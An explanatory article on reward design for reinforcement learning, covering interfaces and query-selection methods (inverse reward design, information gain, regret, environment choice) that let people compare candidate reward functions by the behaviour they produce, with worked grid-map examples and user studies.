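# Interactive interfaces for comparing reward functions by the behaviour they produce

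## Reward functions and why people judge them by behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns or plans by searching for behaviour that earns the highest total score. The reward function is the rule that produces this score by assigning a number to what the agent does at each step. A rule that looks sensible on paper can lead to behaviour nobody wanted, because the agent's software uses only the numbers and has no access to what the person who wrote the rule intended. An interface for comparing reward functions computes how an agent would behave under each of several candidate rules, and a person picks the candidate whose behaviour comes closest to what they want.

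### Terms and formula

An agent acts in an environment, which is everything about the situation except the reward, such as a map with a start, a goal and a set of possible moves. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Running the policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes. The planner is the algorithm that turns a reward function and an environment into a policy or a trajectory. If the environment and the planner stay the same while the reward function changes, any difference in the trajectory comes from the reward function, or from chance if the environment is partly random.

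Most of the reward functions below have a simple shape. The designer lists some features, meaning measurable properties of a state or action, and gives each one a weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this form for a robot arm that carries a cup across a table, with features for the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. The reward in a state s is the weighted sum

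R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of feature values and w the list of weights. The return is the total reward of a trajectory τ. Since the same weights apply at every step, they come out of the sum:

G(τ) = Σₜ w · φ(sₜ) = w · Σₜ φ(sₜ) = w · Φ(τ).

Φ(τ) stands for the feature counts, the total of each feature along the trajectory τ. Reward = weights · features, so return = weights · feature counts.

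Many systems also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. The formula still holds if the features are discounted in the same way. It also holds on average when outcomes are random. In *AMOR*, which presents a system for controlling animated characters and robots, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) show that the expected return equals the weights times the expected totals of the separate reward terms.

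The formula is useful for an interface because it separates the counts, which depend on the trajectory, from the weights, which set how good or bad each counted thing is. People tend to confuse the two, but even if they disagree about how bad it is to walk on grass, they can still agree on how much grass the robot crossed.

### Two routes and two rewards

On map 1, a robot can reach its goal by a short route of 6 steps, 4 of them on grass, or a long route of 12 steps with no grass. Reward A gives −1 per step and a further −1 per grass cell. Reward B gives −1 per step and a further −3 per grass cell. There is no discounting. Under A, the short route has a return of 6 × (−1) + 4 × (−1) = −10. Calculated the same way, its return under B is −18, and the long route's return is −12 under both rewards.

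| Route on map 1 | Steps | Grass cells | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 4 | −10 | −18 |
| Long | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

A planner working from A therefore sends the robot across the grass, and a planner working from B sends it round.

If g is the penalty per grass cell, the short route earns −6 − 4g and the long one −12, so the two tie at g = 1.5 and the long route wins above that. Penalties of 1.4 and 1.6 therefore give different routes despite looking nearly the same, while penalties of 1.6 and 100 give the same route. The threshold of 1.5 comes from the map, where the robot must take six extra steps to avoid four cells of grass, and it appears in neither reward function. The absolute size of the weights is no guide either, since doubling both weights in A changes the returns to −20 and −24 and the short route still wins.

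The true reward is the reward function that would express what the person wants, and nobody has written it down. A and B are proxy rewards, candidates that stand in for it. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step and −2 per grass cell. The short route then has a true return of −14 and the long one −12. Following A loses 2 in true return, and this loss is the regret. Following B gives zero regret on map 1, even though B overstates the grass penalty by half.

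A query is a small set of reward functions or behaviours, such as the pair A and B, from which a person picks the best. The posterior is the set of probabilities that the program assigns to the possible true rewards after the person answers. A risk-neutral planner, which some sources call the "unsafe" planner, maximises the average return over the posterior. A risk-averse planner accepts a lower average return to avoid outcomes that might be bad under some plausible true reward.

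### Why the formula is hard to read

Reward functions are easy to compare by hand when there are two features and two routes, but the comparison soon becomes difficult, even for experts. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which one better matched an expert's preferences. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function here is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

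Participants who saw only the formulas and video clips ranked by the expert picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. Even a participant who picked the better reward every time found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. When participants also saw a score for how closely each reward function agreed with the expert's ranking, the success rate rose to 93%. The sample was small, but the participants did this kind of work professionally or for a degree, and the formula had only four numbers.

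An earlier study of the same task, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), helps to explain the trouble. Of the 30 experts asked to write a reward function for the task, 53% submitted one whose best policy departs from it. Most of the experts (83%) ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, which ignores how rewards add up over a trajectory. One participant gave "hungry but not thirsty" a reward of 0.3, since it is better to be not thirsty than thirsty. But the agent receives that 0.3 at every step it spends in that state, and the best policy under this participant's reward function is to stand at the water and drink for ever. Each number is defensible by itself, so to see the fault a reader must work out in their head what the planner would do. Only 30% of the experts mentioned accumulation at all.

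Small errors can also have large effects. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who built a visual tool for tuning rewards, note that even tiny changes in the reward terms may make an agent behave unstably. Map 1 has a mild version of this at 1.5.

### Looking at what the agent does

Designers mostly judge a reward function by the behaviour it produces rather than by reading it. They write the function, train an agent, watch it, change the weights and start again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had arrived at their published driving rewards. All eight teams that answered described defining a linear reward and adjusting it by hand until the learned driving looked satisfactory.

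People judge reward functions by behaviour for a good reason. Knox and colleagues point out that scoring a trajectory consistently is hard, but saying which of two trajectories is better is sometimes easy. They used this to test published reward functions, comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The crash is clearly worse, yet seven of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns gave it the higher return, an error in the weights that comparing two concrete trajectories exposed.

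*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) goes further and claims that people are much better at evaluating behaviour than at designing rewards. Its experiments do not test this claim, because they used a program in place of a human. The claim is consistent with the studies above, though, and the case for the approach depends on it.

Watching an agent in one environment shows only whether its reward function works in that environment. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks the right flight from a list. An overnight flight was never the best option in that list, so she doesn't think to penalise them, and the agent later books one. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in reward functions written by experts. Of the functions submitted, 83% were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners,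 and 47% when they were in opposite ones.

People also can't always tell what is wrong with a behaviour by watching it. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a real robot arm by demonstration. In one condition the robot first showed how it had learned to perform the task so far, and in another it gave no guidance. The demonstrations that followed were equally unhelpful in both conditions and made the learned reward slightly worse. The reward improved only when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. Teaching a robot is different from choosing between two reward functions, and these participants saw only one run, with no other to compare it with. Still, the result is a reason to show labelled features next to the behaviour.

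### From trial and error to an interface

Mindermann and colleagues suggested a way to make the cycle of adjusting and watching quicker and more orderly. Their method infers the true reward from the designer's answers to a series of queries. In one kind of query, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest. They imagined a graphical interface with a slider for each free weight, which would let the designer see how changing it affects the policy. On map 1, with the step weight fixed at −1, Alice would drag the grass weight down from zero and see the robot keep to the short route until −1.5, where it would switch to the long one. She would find in a few seconds the threshold derived algebraically above.

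Participants who tried *MyoInteract* (2026), a tool for setting up reinforcement learning tasks with simulated users, consistently found its parameter sliders intuitive. This does not show whether they chose better weights.

The greater obstacle has been waiting time, because a slider's usefulness depends on how quickly the planner responds. On a small grid the response is nearly immediate, but where an agent has to learn from scratch, each new setting requires a new training run. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must touch down between two flags. Training was too slow for a live session, so no participant saw an agent trained on their own weights. One group saw the returns their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings. After about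 50 adjustments each, their reward functions produced agents that landed on the pad 20% of the time. With five people in the group and a standard error of 0.20, that average suggests that one reward function worked nearly always and the other four hardly at all. A second group, which also saw a score for agreement with an expert's preferences, reached 63% after about 44 adjustments.

Alegre and colleagues removed the wait by training a single policy that takes the weights as an input. The program draws new random weights for every training episode, so the policy learns to behave suitably under any mixture of its seven reward terms. Training takes about five days for each character, but a user can then change the weights and see the new behaviour without retraining. Tuning a robot's double pirouette this way took about a day, which would have been impractical if each attempt had taken five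 days. Shi and colleagues addressed a different problem, that people are usually shown only two behaviours at a time. Their interface first gives an overview of many behaviours, then lets the user zoom in and filter.

A follow-up to the work of Mindermann and colleagues, which extended their method to batches of environments, proposed a fuller display as future work. The display would show the trajectories that each reward function leads to in one or more environments, preferably ones where the candidates produce very different behaviour or where a single feature dominates. It would also report how each candidate performs on the various features. As a safety measure, it would show how the risk-averse and "unsafe" planners perform at successive stages of the questioning, so that the person could see what behaviour the agent was learning. As in the earlier work, a program that knew the true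 reward supplied the answers, so neither set of results measures how well a real person would choose.

The designer of such an interface first picks the candidate reward functions and then the environments, since an environment helps only if the candidates produce different behaviour in it (on a map without grass, A and B are the same reward). The interface then shows the trajectories side by side, reports the features behind them, and sets the risk-averse plan next to the risk-neutral one. Finally, to check their judgement, someone who chose B after seeing map 1 should look at what B does on a map that played no part in the choice.

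## Choosing which reward functions to compare and learning from the answer

An interface can show a person only a few reward functions at a time, out of a practically unlimited number. The program has to pick ones worth comparing, then work out what the person's choice implies about the true reward. This section first covers how to interpret the choice, because the value of a question depends on what the program would learn from each possible answer.

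### A chosen reward function as evidence

An agent normally treats its reward function as a complete statement of what to pursue. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating it as evidence instead. A designer settles on a reward function because it makes the agent behave well in the environment she is working with, and this reveals very little about anything that environment lacks. In their example, Alice tunes a robot's reward on a map of dirt paths and grass and forgets that lava exists. On that map, a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce identical behaviour. Her choice of the second is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava, and an agent that reasons this way stays uncertain about it. (How a planner should act on the uncertainty is a separate question.)

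The inference rests on one assumption: the better the behaviour a reward function produces, judged by the true reward, the more likely the person is to choose it. In symbols,

P(choose r | true reward r\*) = exp(β · G\*(r)) / Σ exp(β · G\*(r′)).

G\*(r) is the true return of the agent's behaviour under r in the training environment, averaged if outcomes are random. The sum runs over every reward function r′ that the person could have chosen. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

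P(r\* | choose r) ∝ P(choose r | r\*) · P(r\*).

This formula depends on the chosen reward function's weights only through the behaviour they cause, so two candidates that send the robot down the same path count as the same answer.

Without the denominator, a hypothetical true reward that gave every trajectory a high score would look well supported by any choice. Calculating the denominator takes a lot of computation, because the program needs a plan for every option in the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it, since their designer could write down any reward function. If the person chooses between two options, the sum has two terms and the program needs only two plans.

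β is how accurately the person is assumed to choose. At β = 0 the model has them choosing at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. In between, they often make mistakes when the options have similar true returns and rarely when the returns are far apart. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula for a person who settles for a choice that is good enough on average, with a lower β for someone who settles for less. They also note that an infinite β turns each answer into a hard constraint. For example, someone who prefers the long route on map 1 must then have a grass penalty of at least 1.5. Mindermann and colleagues warn that too low a β wastes information and too high a β can overfit, so β may need tuning for each application.

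### One answer on map 1

Suppose the program considers only two possible true rewards, A and B, and gives them even odds. It shows the person what the robot does under each and asks which is better. Picking A means picking the short route, and picking B means picking the long one. With β = 0.5, the probability that someone whose true reward is B picks B is

exp(0.5 × −12) / [exp(0.5 × −12) + exp(0.5 × −18)] = 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953.

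| True reward | True return of short route | True return of long route | Probability of picking A | Probability of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −12 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| B | −18 | −12 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

If the person picks B, the posterior probability of B is 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.269) = 0.78. If they pick A, the posterior probability of A is 0.94. Picking A is stronger evidence because someone whose true reward is B would lose 6 by picking A, and mistakes that large are rare under the model. Someone whose true reward is A would lose only 2 by picking B, and under the model they do so with probability 0.269.

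These numbers depend heavily on β. An answer of B would move the posterior only to 0.59 at β = 0.1, but close to 1 at β = 5. Because β multiplies a return, its value has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every weight in A and B leaves both routes unchanged but doubles the gaps between returns, which raises the posterior from 0.78 to 0.89.

The true reward in the running example subtracts 2 per grass cell, so it is neither A nor B. If the program gives all three rewards an equal prior, an answer of B leaves A with a probability of 0.14, the true reward with 0.37 and B with 0.49. B and the true reward send the robot the same way, but B is more probable because, under the model, a person who minds grass more makes fewer mistakes. If a person is more accurate than β = 0.5 implies, they will pick the long route every time, and the program will wrongly infer a severe dislike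 of grass. Map 1 has only two routes, so the remedy is to ask on another map.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

Inverse reward design learns from one choice, the reward function the designer ends up with. Mindermann and colleagues' active inverse reward design instead asks the designer a series of small queries, which can reveal preferences that the single choice leaves out. In the flight-booking example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She stops adjusting the reward once the agent picks the $7 non-stop flight, the best one on the list, and nothing she has done by then reveals how she feels about overnight flights.

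The program can find out by offering a choice that leaves out the best flight. It shows Alice two reward functions that both give stops a weight of zero but differ on price and overnight travel. One leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, so the program learns that she would pay to avoid flying overnight.

Asking a person to choose freely from all the reward functions reveals only which behaviour is best. With five candidates and a person who never errs, that question has five possible outcomes, however often the program repeats it. Questions about pairs can recover the full ranking, which has 120 possible orders. The ranking below first place matters because the best behaviour in the training environment may not be available elsewhere, and the agent must then choose among options that Alice never saw it choose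 between.

### Building a query by information gain

Mindermann and colleagues pick the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about the true reward. It equals

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known),

with both terms measured as entropy, in bits. The first term favours questions whose answer the program can't predict. The second removes questions that are unpredictable only because the person would be guessing. For A against B on map 1, the program expects an answer of B with probability 0.61, which is 0.96 bits of uncertainty. If the true reward were known, 0.56 bits would remain on average. The expected gain is therefore about 0.41 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the question.

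Searching every possible query is out of the question, since there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 reward functions from 100. The program builds the query greedily instead:

1. Before the session, it samples a pool of candidate reward functions, plans with each one and stores the trajectories.
2. It starts the query with one candidate picked at random.
3. It tries adding each of the others in turn, computes the information gain of the enlarged query, and keeps the best addition.
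4. It repeats step 3 until the query is full, which takes about 400 evaluations for a query of 5 from a pool of 100.
5. The person picks an option, the program updates the posterior, and the process returns to step 2.

The program does no planning while the person waits. The small pool still covers most of the behaviours, because many reward functions lead to the same one. The pool doesn't limit what the program can infer, since the program updates its beliefs over a much larger space of possible true rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which extends the method, fills the query without the pool. It starts each new option at random weights and adjusts them to raise the information gain.

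The formula can underweight an answer when two rewards in a query produce the same behaviour. Suppose a query on map 1 contains A, B and a third reward with a penalty of 5 per grass cell. B and the third reward both send the robot the long way, so the model counts that route twice and assigns a higher probability to people choosing it by accident. An answer in favour of the long route then raises the posterior for B to only 0.70, instead of 0.78. An interface should merge candidates that behave identically before presenting a query.

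A language model can also write the candidate reward functions, as one does for a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025). That paper's program keeps the candidates that agree best with the preferences collected so far and trains an agent on each. A second model ranks the agents from their observed behaviour, so the person comments only on the winner. This is a sensible way to find a good agent but, by the argument above, a poor way to learn what the person thinks of the alternatives.

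### Freeing a few weights

In the queries described so far, the person compares whole reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues noted that when two candidates differ on many features, the person may struggle to say which is better overall, because some differences will favour one and some the other. Their alternative is the feature query, the kind with sliders, in which the person sets only one or a few weights.

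Each question includes fixed values for all the other weights, so every slider setting produces a specific trajectory to look at. If the program only asked how bad grass is compared with an extra step, the person would have to imagine every situation in which the answer might matter. The program picks the free features greedily, as before, and tunes the fixed weights to make the answer as informative as possible. For this calculation, it treats each slider as having only a few positions (nine when one weight is free, three per weight when three are free), although the person can use a finer scale. In the most computationally demanding settings, this took a few seconds per query on one graphics processor. Tuning the fixed weights improved the results, but choosing the free features well and leaving the other weights at zero already worked well.

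The main advantage of a feature query is that it covers many reward functions at once, but the slider's exact position may not be informative. With the step weight fixed at −1 on map 1, stopping the slider at either −2 or −3 selects the long route, so the program should learn the same thing from both positions.

### The tests with a simulated human

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two domains. In the flight-shopping domain, the agent chooses one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. Chilly World is a ten-by-ten grid with random walls and 20 objects, where the agent should approach "hot" objects and avoid "cold" ones. The features are the distances to the objects. In each domain, they ran 20 queries in one training environment. They then had the agent plan in 100 new environments, using the average reward under the posterior, and measured its regret.

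The first experiment used randomly chosen queries. Large queries did better at the start, since choosing the best of many options reveals a lot when the program has no information yet. After as few as five questions, small queries led to lower regret than repeated free choice from the whole set. Queries chosen by information gain did much better than random ones, and their advantage grew over the session as random queries became less likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Building queries greedily worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

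In a harder test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, while every reward function in the queries was still a plain weighted sum. The program could recover such a reward from the behaviour people chose. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident but the agent still did badly in new environments, so a narrow posterior does not show that the inferred reward is correct.

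A program sampled all the answers from the formula above with β = 0.5, and the inference assumed the same formula and β. The model of the person was therefore exactly right, which it never will be with real people. This most weakens the comparison of query sizes. Larger queries of whole reward functions reduced total regret over the session, but that result assumes people judge a large set as accurately as a small one, which Mindermann and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

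### Reward functions or trajectories

If people judge reward functions by looking at trajectories, the program could ask them to compare trajectories directly. Jeon and colleagues show that the two questions have the same mathematical form. In both, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × true return). The only difference is that a trajectory is already behaviour, while a reward function has to be mapped to the behaviour it produces in the agent. On map 1, asking "A or B?" therefore leads to the same posterior as asking "short route or long route?"

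Mindermann and colleagues argue that a good query is easier to find among reward functions than among trajectories, because the space of reward functions is much smaller. They also point out that when reward functions are compared, every trajectory shown is the best one for some reward function, which makes it easier to understand than a random one. A reward function can also produce behaviour in several environments, and the person can judge it on all of them together. However, every candidate needs a planner good enough to show the behaviour it really leads to, since a failure of the planner would look to the person like a fault in the reward function.

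Trajectory comparisons are still more common, and most of the evidence on how to choose questions comes from them. A program can also use the same measure, expected information gain, to choose between kinds of question. When Jeon and colleagues tried this, the program mostly chose demonstrations early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

### Information gain, ease and regret

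Before information gain, a popular rule for choosing questions was volume removal, which selects questions to rule out as many possible rewards as it can. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that a useless question, comparing two identical trajectories, gets the best score under this rule because the program can't predict which one the person will pick. Nearly identical options also make bad questions, such as whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain gives the identical pair a score of zero, since the person's uncertainty about the answer cancels the program's. It therefore leads to easier questions without a separate rule for easiness.

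Studies with people supported this. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a physical robot 15 questions from each method. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated ones.

A different weakness of information gain is that it counts knowledge of the weights even when that knowledge would not change the robot's plan. Suppose the program has narrowed the grass penalty on map 1 to either 3 or 5. The robot takes the long way with either penalty. Asking about the two routes again would still yield about 0.02 bits, because a person with the higher penalty would make slightly fewer mistakes, but no answer could change the plan. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that a program seeking information about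 the reward may ask about states the agent already knows to avoid.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by how much would be lost by following the wrong reward. For each pair of possible true rewards, their program adds the loss from following the second when the first is true to the loss from following the first when the second is true. It multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both rewards and selects the pair with the highest score for the next question. They measure loss as a ratio of costs, but differences in return also work. On map 1, with A and B each at probability 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 2. For penalties of 3 and 5, the score is zero, so the program moves on to another pair.

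Wilde and colleagues ran simulations but no user study. The two methods did about equally well on a driving task with four features. On a navigation task with 19 weights, the regret method found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. The regret questions were also easier to answer on the driving task, where the simulated user answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% of the information gain questions.

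Regret suits an interface that compares reward functions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that the method needs no calculation over possible answers, but that each option must be the best behaviour for some possible user. The planner here already produces such options. However, regret calculated on map 1 applies only to that map. On a map where avoiding four grass cells takes 16 extra steps, the robot crosses the grass with a penalty of 3 and goes round it with a penalty of 5, so the distinction the program ignored now matters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which behaviour counts, using examples from the place where the agent will work. Their method beat information gain when the program learned in one setting and applied the reward in another, again with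 simulated answers. If the designer knows where the agent will be used, it makes sense to choose questions by their consequences there. Otherwise information gain is the safer default, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) applies it to the choice of environments as well.

A program can also tell the person what a question is about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aimed queries at the features that earlier teaching had left unclear and told the person which features these were. In their study with 12 people, both steps improved the learned reward, and naming the feature made the questions easier. In simulations with one unclear feature, though, the benefit of naming it peaked early and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

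The program should stop when no remaining question is worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information gain of each query and end the session when even the best query scores below zero. The penalty can rise with the number of similar questions the person has already seen. This is useful because the information gain formula treats every answer as an independent judgement. After one answer of B on map 1, it still assigns 0.32 bits to the identical question, although most people would just repeat their answer.

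### "About equal" and "cannot tell"

Forcing a choice between two options that a person finds equally good adds noise. Bıyık and colleagues allow a third answer, "about equal", governed by a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices. With β included, the probabilities are

P(pick 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + β(G₂ − G₁))],

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(pick 1) · P(pick 2),

where G₁ and G₂ are the true returns of the two options. At δ = 0 the third answer disappears and the original formula returns.

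An "about equal" answer is evidence about the person's reward, so the update should include it. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1 on map 1, someone whose true reward is A gives this answer with probability 0.38, because the routes differ by only 2 under A. They differ by 6 under B, so someone whose true reward is B gives it with probability 0.10. The answer therefore raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.79. Offering this option also makes a clear choice stronger evidence, because the person could have declined to choose. Picking the long route raises the probability of B to 0.88, compared with 0.78 without the option. The option increases the question's expected information gain from 0.41 to 0.50 bits. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, it also reduced the number of wrong answers.

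A person may answer "cannot tell" because the animation was too fast or the map too crowded, which has nothing to do with the true reward. The answer is then equally likely under A and B, so the posterior should not change. Recording it as "about equal" would cut the probability of B to 0.21 because of a bad display. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) asked participants after each question whether they could tell the options apart, but used the replies to assess the questions, not to update the reward. An interface should offer "cannot tell" and "about equal" as separate buttons, and respond to "cannot tell" by showing the same comparison more clearly or asking a different question.

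## Choosing the environments in which behaviour is shown

Comparing two well-chosen reward functions is still useless if the person sees the behaviour they produce on the wrong map. On map 2, the robot can take a 6-step route with 2 steps on grass or a 14-step route with none. The penalty per grass cell is still 1 under A and 3 under B.

| Route on map 2 | Steps | Grass cells | Return under A | Return under B |
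|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 2 | −8 | −12 |
| Long | 14 | 0 | −14 | −14 |

The robot crosses the grass under both rewards, so the person sees the same trajectory twice. They pick A with probability 0.5 whatever their true reward is, so the posterior does not change.

Map 2 can still separate other pairs of candidates. The threshold penalty, at which the two routes tie, was 1.5 on map 1. On map 2, where the robot takes 8 extra steps to avoid 2 cells of grass, it is 8/2 = 4. Two candidates behave differently on a map only if its threshold lies between their penalties. Map 2 therefore separates penalties of 3 and 5, which map 1 can't, but not penalties of 1 and 3. Neither map separates B from the true reward, whose penalty is 2. That would take a threshold between 2 and 3, such as the 2.5 given by a detour of 10 extra steps around 4 cells of grass.

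In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call an environment non-distinguishing for a proxy reward if every policy that is best under the proxy is also best under the true reward. Map 2 is non-distinguishing for both A and B, because the short route is the right one there. Map 1 exposes the fault in A, but neither map exposes the fault in B.

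### Environments that separate the candidates

It is better to score an environment by the information gain of the comparison it allows than by how different the candidates' trajectories look, since information gain takes into account what the person might care about. For example, if two candidates send the robot around opposite sides of a pond by equally good routes, the trajectories look different but the person has no reason to prefer either.

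Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, built a program that searches for the environment and the pair of trajectories together:

1. The program proposes settings for the environment, such as the positions of objects on a table or the surfaces of the roads in a street network.
2. It samples possible true rewards from the posterior, keeps a varied subset and plans a trajectory with each.
3. It calculates the information gain of every pair of trajectories and keeps the best pair.
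4. It uses that score to decide which settings to try next. When the search ends, the person sees the best pair in the best environment found.

In simulations with 10 artificial users, removing the search over environments made learning slower or less accurate in all three test tasks. Choosing the same number of environments at random was also worse in nearly every case. The exception was a navigation task in which a rival method used random trajectories that didn't have to reach the goal. These trajectories covered a wide range of features, but people later found them hard to interpret.

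Tung and colleagues also ran a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. They measured how well the learned reward correlated with the one participants had been told to teach. When a robot arm had to avoid carrying coffee over electronics, the median correlation was 0.97 with their method, 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 with a method that stayed in one environment. In a delivery task with different road surfaces, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Participants also found the questions easier with Tung and colleagues' method. The three methods generated their trajectories differently, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the environments. The evidence for that effect comes mainly from the simulations.

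Another way to score an environment is by how much the best plan under the current posterior would lose there on average. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where this loss is largest. If A and B are equally likely, the best plan on map 1 is the long route, which loses 2 if A is true and nothing if B is true, an average of 1. On map 2 the short route loses nothing either way, so the program shows map 1. Once the program has narrowed the penalty down to 3 or 5, the scores swap, because the long route on map 1 is certain to be right, while either route on map 2 has an even chance of losing 2.

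This method was designed for learning from demonstrations, but the score works just as well for comparisons. It also avoids impossible environments. If no plan can do well, none can fall far short of the best, so the regret is low.

Both scores depend on the posterior. If every reward that is plausible under the posterior leads to the same behaviour on a map, the program won't show that map, even if the behaviour is terrible.

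### Environments where one feature dominates

Designers can spare the person from comparing many features at once by letting only a few weights vary, or by building maps where one feature accounts for most of the difference, as grass does on map 1. Such maps are easy to read and show when a weight has the wrong sign or is far too large or too small.

Maps that contain only one kind of difficult terrain are less useful for revealing trade-offs. Suppose one set of maps shows that avoiding a grass cell is worth between 1.5 and 4 extra steps, and another set shows that avoiding a mud cell is worth between 3 and 6. Because these ranges overlap, they don't determine which the robot should cross if it has to cross one. A map with both would settle this directly.

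When Merker and colleagues told participants which feature to concentrate on, one participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves. An interface could start with maps dominated by one feature, then show maps with several.

### Edge cases proposed by a program

Designers usually discover edge cases by accident, when a reward function that passed every earlier test fails in a new situation. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan had a program look for these situations during development. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments seen so far. The program then updates its posterior over the true reward function, as in inverse reward design, and proposes another environment. The designer revises the reward function, and the cycle repeats.

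To pick the next environment, the program draws 64 candidates at random from a large set and calculates the information gain of each. It represents the posterior by 500 possible true rewards, so each proposal requires 32,000 plans. Each proposal took four minutes on a rented cloud computer, even with a fast planner that handled hundreds of problems at once. In a live session, the program would have to prepare its proposals in advance.

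In the test task, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane of a simplified three-lane motorway. Varying the starting positions of two other cars and two traffic cones gave about 274,000 environments for development. The reward had six features: speed, control effort, lane position, closeness to cars, closeness to cones, and leaving the road. He and Dragan compared their method with two simpler ones, which chose environments either at random or by "difficulty", measured by adding up 1/distance for every car and cone.

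With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to significantly lower regret in new environments than either alternative. The difficulty score did poorly because it kept producing similar crowded scenes, which the designer's earlier revisions had probably dealt with already. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, there were only two other cars on the road, but the current reward function still made the car crash.

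He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. No true reward was available this time, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions, leaving the road and driving too fast. The experts' rewards caused the fewest violations on average when the program chose the environments by information gain.

A program that searched only for environments where the car breaks a rule would be simpler, but it would miss failures that nobody had thought to define. Several of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases involved no violation. In some, the car narrowly avoided a collision, and no rule prohibited near misses. The rules also allow tailgating, though most people would object to it. A person watching the trajectory can object to such behaviour even when no rule covers it.

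### Why ordinary environments belong in the display

A display of only edge cases misrepresents how the candidates would perform in use. Suppose 95 of every 100 journeys are like map 2 and 5 are like map 1. Someone choosing between A and a reward with a penalty of 5 per grass cell sees only map 1, because that is where A fails. A loses 2 in true return there and the other reward loses nothing, so the person rejects A. On map 2, though, the penalty of 5 sends the robot on a needless detour that loses 4.

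| Reward | Regret on map 1 | Regret on map 2 | Average regret in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (penalty 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty 5 | 0 | 4 | 3.8 |

In ordinary use, the reward that looked perfect is 38 times worse than the one that failed. A random sample of likely journeys would have shown this. The rare failure could still matter more if it were a crash instead of a few trampled grass cells, so the person needs to see both kinds of map and know how common each is.

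A random sample has the opposite weakness. If one map in a hundred separates the candidates, a sample of ten has a 90% chance of containing none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar problem when training agents to guide a mouse to cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese, unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A second task needed about the same share of distinguishing levels, and a third needed about 1%. Training on the levels with the highest estimated regret usually raised the share of distinguishing levels and made the agents more reliable, but it worked less well when distinguishing levels were extremely rare.

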